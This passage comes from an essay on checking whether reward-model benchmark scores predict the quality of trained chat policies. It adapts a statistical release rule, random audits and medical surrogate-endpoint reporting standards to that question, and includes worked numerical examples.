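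The final stage raised the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a test in which a Claude model compares the policy's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. It rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the instruction-following and mathematics tests that the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

This result counts somewhat against a strict rule on lineage, since a Qwen-based reward model improved a GLM policy, though with GRPO rather than PPO. It doesn't show that the team chose the best reward model, because they report results for only one. Their "external diagnostic" during training was the same reward model's score on Arena-Hard prompts, which can show whether the gains extend to new prompts but not whether the reward model overrates the answers. The outside evidence comes from the Claude comparisons and the other tests,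 and no people rated the answers.

### How a laboratory could validate its own benchmark

A laboratory that trains many policies could use its records to skip some pilots, by adapting Schultzberg's rule for releasing software changes without an experiment on users. Each record would cover one swap of reward models, giving the change in benchmark score and the difference in quality between two policies trained identically except for that swap.

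Agreement between score and outcome on individual cases can't replace such records. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, a quick measure of response had a correlation of 0.77, across customers, with the outcome that mattered. Yet it ranked the messages in exactly the wrong order, and software that maximized it did 50% worse than choosing messages at random.

The laboratory first has to decide which swaps are comparable, for example those within one lineage under one algorithm. It then estimates how strongly the two kinds of change go together, after subtracting the known measurement noise from the variation in each. Schultzberg's support chatbot can serve as the example again, this time with records of 200 past changes:

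| | Offline test score | Requests resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Average change (percentage points) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Observed variance | 5 | 0.18 |
| Variance from measurement noise | 1 | 0.09 |
| True variance | 4 | 0.09 |

The true R² of 0.6 corresponds to a covariance of 0.465 between the true changes. The score of the next change will be noisy too, so the team has to divide this covariance by the variance of the noisy scores, which is 5, to make a prediction. Each extra point on the test predicts 0.465 / 5, or 0.093, extra points in resolved requests.

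Suppose a new change raises the test score by 2 points. Then

predicted gain = 0.05 + 0.093 × (2.0 − 0.5) = 0.19 points

The true gain varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22, which leaves a 19% chance that the change does nothing or makes the chatbot worse. If the team accepts a risk of at most 10%, it has to run the experiment. With a rise of 3.5 points, the predicted gain would be 0.33 and the risk 6%, so the team could release the change without it. The team releases the change if the score rises by more than 2.94 points, drops it if the score falls by more than 3.02, and runs the experiment for anything in between.

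Even a fairly strong relationship settles few cases:

| True R² | Ship above | Shipped | Killed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 3% | under 1% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Few laboratories are likely to have enough comparable records. In Schultzberg's simulations, with the risk limit set at 5%, one record in five produced a rule that exceeded the limit when each record held 100 past changes, and about one in 17 did when each held 400. Malik and colleagues' 17 PPO runs would give at most 16 swaps against a common baseline, and any error in measuring the baseline would affect all 16.

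Mixing dissimilar swaps is more dangerous than having few swaps. In another simulation, one change in five came from a hidden group in which the test score predicted little. The rule was supposed to limit harmful or useless changes to 10% of those shipped, but they made up 26%. Reward models from a mismatched lineage could form such a group if the laboratory didn't record lineage.

Schultzberg also applied the rule to the 183 Upworthy headline experiments. Clarity ratings predicted clicks so poorly that the threshold for shipping was 134 points on a scale of 0 to 100, so every headline went to a live experiment. Dividing the experiments into ten kinds of headline change didn't help, because each kind had at most 27 experiments and none showed a clear relationship. Approving nothing was the right response to such uninformative ratings, but it means the example can't show whether the rule's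 approvals would be sound.

### Why the rule needs random audits

A laboratory that adopts high-scoring reward models without a pilot will still train a policy with each one, but it can't tell whether the switch helped unless it also does a matching run with the old reward model. High-scoring reward models are also the most likely to have gained their scores by fitting the benchmark.

Schultzberg proposes running the experiment on a random sample of the approved changes as well. In one simulation, a flaw let some changes raise the test score without helping users, and the share of shipped changes that were harmful or useless rose to 31%, against a promised limit of 10%. The team detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs when it watched just the changes in the middle range, which it was testing anyway. When it audited 40% of the approved changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically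 after three or four rounds of releases.

That detection took roughly 27 audits. A laboratory that replaces its reward model a few times a year would need years to run that many, so it would do better to train the comparison policy every time. A clean record of audits also doesn't prove that the score is reliable. Chen found that some violations of a surrogate's assumptions are large enough to ruin an estimate but too small for a statistical check to detect. Larger samples made smaller violations detectable, but some that could ruin an estimate still went undetected.

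Accelerated approval has a stricter formal rule, since every drug is supposed to get a confirmatory trial. Follow-up for surrogate trials in general has been less consistent. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Scoping and targeted reviews to support development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions*, cite a review of 220 cardiovascular trials that used surrogates, of which only 59 had evidence confirming a benefit to patients. A laboratory can avoid the long delays of drug trials by starting the comparison run on the day it adopts the new reward model. It can also audit a few of the candidates it rejected to check whether the benchmark is discarding good ones.

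### What a reward model paper should report

Outside developers rarely have access to a laboratory's records, so they depend on what it publishes. Medicine now has a reporting standard for this situation. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) modifies nine items in the usual checklist for trial reports and adds two, to cover trials whose main outcome is a surrogate. The work began with complaints like those of Ciani and colleagues, who wanted each report to state plainly that the outcome is a surrogate, explain why the investigators used it and give evidence that it is valid.

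Applied to a paper that introduces a reward model and rates it by benchmark accuracy, the same standard would ask for:

- a statement that accuracy stands in for something else, and what that is, such as the quality of a chat policy trained with GRPO
- the reason for relying on it, which will usually be the cost of training policies
- the evidence that it predicts that outcome, including how many reward models and which algorithms and lineages the evidence covers, or an admission that there is none

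The guideline encourages investigators to measure the outcome that matters as a secondary result, which helps reveal harm and lets others test the surrogate. It doesn't require anyone to change a study's design. A reward model paper could include this outcome by comparing the behaviour of a policy trained with the new reward model and one trained with its predecessor.

Under another item, investigators should tell trial participants that the study used a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues could not find a published report that did so effectively, so they adapted an example from a trial protocol. People who download a reward model may be the nearest equivalent to those participants, and its download page could include a warning that the benchmark score is a surrogate.

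By design, the guideline doesn't cover how to judge a validation method. A paper could therefore meet the guideline by citing a correlation from seven reward models, and readers would still have to judge how strong that evidence is.
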